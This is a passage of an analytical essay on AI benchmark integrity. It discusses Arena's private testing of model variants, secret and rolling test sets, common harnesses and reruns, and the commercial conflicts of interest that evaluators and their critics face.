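Here n is the number of battles the pair has had, and σ measures how much their results vary. The difference is how much one more battle would shrink the error. If σ is the same for both pairs, a pair with 100 battles gets about 31 times the priority of a pair with 1,000. Neglected models would get more votes, but visitors who come to use the best models for free would see those models less often. Arena said in April 2026 that it might show new and leading models more often. The newer policy drops this example and mentions only adjustments for "leaderboard integrity and overall user experience".

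### Publishing the scores or limiting the tests

If the Arena published every variant's score, companies could still pick the best one, but readers could estimate how much of its lead was luck. Suppose 27 variants have 3,000 votes each, which gives each score a standard error of 6.3 points. If the 27 scores have a standard deviation of 21 points, about nine tenths of the winner's lead is real. If their standard deviation is about 6 points, the lead is probably all luck. Readers can't calculate this today because they don't know the number of variants or their scores.

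Arena publishes a "rank spread" next to each rank, which is the range of ranks a model could hold, given the confidence intervals. The spread shows near-ties that the rank column no longer shows. But an ordinary confidence interval doesn't account for a company having picked the model because it scored high.

Competitors could learn from published scores what a company is working on. Using codenames or delaying publication until the model's release would help. A company could also avoid publication by testing early variants elsewhere and submitting only the finalists to the Arena. Automatic judges make such testing inexpensive. Arena introduced AutoEvals in July 2026, according to its *Product Changelog*. AutoEvals ranks models using reward models (programs that predict people's preferences) built on millions of Arena votes. A developer with access to such a predictor could compare hundreds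 of variants without any public battles.

Limiting the number of private variants reduces the gain but doesn't remove it. If the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the best of three leads the average variant by about 18 points, compared with 42 for the best of 27. Singh and colleagues give three variants "concurrently" as an example of a limit, but a company could get around that by testing nine batches of three, one after another. The cap for each model launch that they propose elsewhere in the paper prevents this.

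The proposed cap is meant to apply to a whole company because outsiders can't verify the size or type of a model that runs on its developer's computers. A company launching five models of different sizes would have fewer tests than models. It might also be tempted to enter variants through a partner.

### Keeping the questions secret

Held-out test sets stop developers from downloading the questions. They are the main defence in the Artificial Analysis index, which now gives most of its weight to private tests. But an evaluator can test a closed model only by sending the questions to the developer's servers, where the developer could record them. If the developer knew which account belonged to the evaluator, it could find the questions without searching all its traffic.

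Evaluators have several ways to limit this risk:

| Method | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A promise not to train on the questions | Open use of the questions in training | Outsiders can't check it, and the company may still use the test to compare models |
| An agreement to delete the questions after answering | Later use of the questions | The evaluator has to trust that the company deletes them |
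| Keeping the answers back | Copying the answer key | The company can have people or models solve the questions |
| Running the model on the evaluator's own computers | Any exposure to the developer | Most companies won't hand over their best models |

OpenAI promised Epoch AI that it would not train on FrontierMath, but the promise was only verbal. Epoch also withheld some of the solutions. Evaluators can run open-weight models on their own computers, so the test questions never reach the developer. Kaggle competitions can do the same by running participants' programs without internet access. ARC Prize calls the set it uses to test commercial models "semi-private", and the term fits any test that passes through other companies' servers.

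Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Because SWE-bench Pro's tasks were public, OpenAI and an outside auditor could show that many were broken. Almost everyone had to rely on Epoch to find and correct FrontierMath's errors, and the corrected version came out about 19 months after the benchmark was announced. Until then, people outside Epoch and OpenAI had little chance of noticing when a model lost points for a correct answer.

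An evaluator can let outsiders check part of a secret test by publishing old questions when it retires them, or by publishing a sample that is as hard as the rest. Comparing a model's scores on the sample and on the secret questions can also reveal training on the published ones, but only if the effect is large. With 500 public and 500 private questions and scores near 60%, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 3 points, so a gap of less than 6 points could be luck.

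Even when a test is perfectly secret, everyone has to trust the evaluator to be honest and competent. A second organisation could review the questions and retest some of the models under a confidentiality agreement, but this makes the test more expensive and gives more people a chance to leak it.

### Replacing the questions regularly

Some benchmarks keep adding new questions, so their questions don't have to stay secret for long. LiveCodeBench collects problems from programming contests and records their publication dates, so testers can count only the problems published after a model's training data ends. LiveBench draws questions with definite answers from recent sources such as mathematics competitions, research papers and news articles. MathArena tests models on mathematics competitions soon after they take place, before the solutions have had time to spread.

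Benchmarks that regularly add new questions are good at preventing memorization, and outsiders can inspect the questions afterwards. Their main drawback is that they need a constant supply of good questions. A comparison between several models is fair only on questions that are new to all of them, and there may be few of those. Suppose a benchmark adds 50 problems a month and the newest model's training data ends at the end of June. By the end of September, testers have 150 usable problems, and a score near 60% has a standard error of 4 percentage points. If another company then releases a model with training data through the end of August, only 50 problems remain for comparing it with the others.

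Testers also have to trust what developers say about when their training data ends. A company may give the cutoff date for its main training run but add newer material in post-training.

New questions can be harder or easier than the old ones, so one model's score in March is hard to compare with another's in September. Organisers have to rerun the older models on the new questions, which costs money and is impossible once a company has withdrawn a model. Contests for people stop being useful when the best models solve nearly everything in them, and evaluators then have to write harder questions themselves. Lambert thinks people underestimate how hard independent evaluation is.

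Renewing the problems doesn't stop developers from practicing for them, because next month's contest will probably look much like last month's. An old problem may also reappear in a new contest with different wording.

### A common harness and independent reruns

Testing every model in a common harness prevents a company from comparing its new model in a favourable setup with a competitor's in a poor one. But the common harness may switch off features that customers would use, which was OpenAI's complaint about ARC-AGI-3. Instead of choosing one harness, a leaderboard can publish a score from the common harness and another from the company's own, as ARC Prize does.

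Both scores need a full description of the test, including the exact model version, reasoning effort, tools, number of attempts, grader, number of questions, time limits and internet access. Publishing the complete records of the attempts would let outsiders look for copied answers, but it would also reveal a secret test's questions.

Disclosure only helps if people notice it. Meta disclosed its experimental Maverick in the launch material, but experienced readers missed it. Arena puts the harness and effort level in a model's name, which is therefore better than a footnote. Arena is less clear about system prompts. Its April policy let companies choose one for a public model, but the newer version neither explicitly allows nor forbids this.

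Independent reruns prevent a company from reporting only its luckiest run and can expose simple mistakes, but they are expensive for long tasks. A single run of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost $26,098, so three runs at the same setting, to measure how much the score varies, would cost about $78,000.

The evaluator also needs access to the same model that customers get. Arena requires companies to keep a released model available for at least 30 days, which leaves time for a rerun, but a company that recognises the evaluator's account could give it a better version. The evaluator can check for this by buying access through an ordinary account and comparing the results. The evaluator should also be free to publish its findings. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Even if the approval changed nothing in that case, a company with such a right could block a bad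 result.

### How the Arena makes money

Arena became a company in 2025 and now sells evaluations to the developers it ranks. Its first paid product came out in September 2025, when it was called LMArena, and offered customers detailed evaluations based on its users' votes, samples of the feedback, and guaranteed delivery times. LMArena (2026) named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies it works with.

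| Date | Money raised | Valuation | Annualized revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | $100 million | About $600 million | – |
| January 2026 | $150 million | $1.7 billion | Over $30 million |
| October 2026 | $200 million | $3.1 billion | Over $100 million |

The amount for May 2025 comes from CNA's *AI startup LMArena triples its valuation to $1.7 billion in latest fundraise*, and the valuation is inferred from LMArena's statement that it had nearly tripled by January. The October figures come from HedgeCo.Net, an investment site, in *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Annualized revenue extrapolates recent sales to a full year, so Arena hasn't necessarily earned $100 million in any twelve months.

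When the company began selling evaluations, it committed to evaluating all models with the same method, reserving a "sizable portion" of its sampling for public and open-source models, keeping key datasets public, and offering flexible prices to open-weight developers and non-profit institutions. Its policy makes the sampling commitment more specific by limiting private variants to 40% of the places in battles.

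Arena has published its ranking code, part of its data and the entire history of its leaderboards, so anyone can look for errors in how the rankings are calculated. But Singh and colleagues found that the published data leaves out private battles, the ones paying customers are most interested in.

*Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model*, by Sacra, a firm that researches private companies for investors, argues that Arena has to be neutral to stay in business. Customers pay for a ranking that people trust, so any suspicion of special treatment would make the product less valuable. This is a good reason to think Arena won't sell first place, but it is less reassuring about small advantages that outsiders wouldn't notice. Sacra's *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns* warns that even an appearance of influence could damage public trust.

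Arena's pricing creates a more specific conflict of interest. According to Sacra, customers pay by the number of battles, votes and prompts they use, so Arena earns more when companies test more. A strict limit on private variants would probably reduce its revenue. But money may not be why Arena has no such limit, since it allowed multiple tests before it had a paid product and had already counted more than 300 pre-release tests by April 2025.

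Changes to the scoring method also affect Arena's customers. When Arena revised its steerability score in September 2026, it said that the newest frontier models need fewer corrections and that the old score had missed this advantage. The change was sensible, but it helped the kind of model that Arena's largest customers make. Outsiders have to judge every such change on its merits.

### Other evaluators and their critics

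Like Arena, other evaluators have a stake in their rankings. Zhang's *LMArena* reports that Meta paid $14.8 billion for 49% of Scale AI in June 2025. Scale helps run several benchmarks on which Meta's models compete. Sacra's *Design Arena conflict of interest* finds the same problem at Design Arena, where ranked companies are also customers. It contrasts Design Arena with Vals AI, which advertises its independence from any single model developer. But an evaluator with that independence can still rely on the AI industry for its income.

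Many critics of rankings also have something to sell. Sacra notes that Surge AI and Mercor use public benchmarks to help sell their data and other services, and Surge is one of the Arena's harshest critics. Cursor promoted its own private benchmark in its study of copied answers. They may still be right, and such critics often have the expertise and motive to find real faults. Their evidence deserves more trust when others can check it. Singh and colleagues, some of whom work for a ranked developer, published the labels and sample responses behind their count of private variants, but Surge did not explain how it chose the 500 votes it examined.

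### Keeping private tests without hiding the results

Arena considers private testing useful. Zhang writes that it helps companies choose from dozens of internal candidates and avoid damaging mistakes at launch. Users also benefit if a company finds a fault before millions of people encounter it. Singh and colleagues agree that private tests can be justified, since they let the public try models in development while the makers stay anonymous.

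LayerLens' *The Great AI Benchmark Mirage* relays an objection from the newsletter TheSequence that giving every company the same right to submit variants isn't enough for fairness, because companies with more resources and faster release cycles can use it more. Charging by volume adds to this advantage. Flexible prices help small developers pay for tests, but they don't help those who can only afford to train one version of their model.

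Both sides could accept a system that separates private testing from the public score. Companies could test as many variants as they liked and use the results to improve their models. The Arena would calculate the public score only from votes cast after the release, so a variant chosen partly because it got lucky in private testing wouldn't carry that luck into its ranking. After the release, the Arena would also publish the number of variants and all their scores under codenames, so readers could see how much choice the company had.

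Collecting new votes needn't take long. LMArena reported more than 2 million votes a month in 2025. A model that appeared in 1% of those battles would collect 3,000 votes in about five days, though the total covers several leaderboards and some would take longer. Arena's preliminary label already comes close to this approach, but the policy doesn't require Arena to drop the old votes. Arena did drop them for Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards, so the method is practical. It would mainly hurt companies that want to announce a final score on launch day or hide the variants that did badly.

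This system would not stop a company from choosing the variant with the most appealing style, but readers could see when this had happened if Arena also published each variant's style-controlled score. If the winner leads the average variant by 40 points in the ordinary ranking but by only 5 with style control, most of its lead comes from length and formatting. Confident mistakes are harder to detect this way, but the factuality leaderboard that Arena introduced in July 2026 also accounts for the accuracy of answers.

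Companies that run many tests would still receive more conversation data. The Arena could reduce this advantage by giving all developers the same prompts after a delay, once it has removed personal information.
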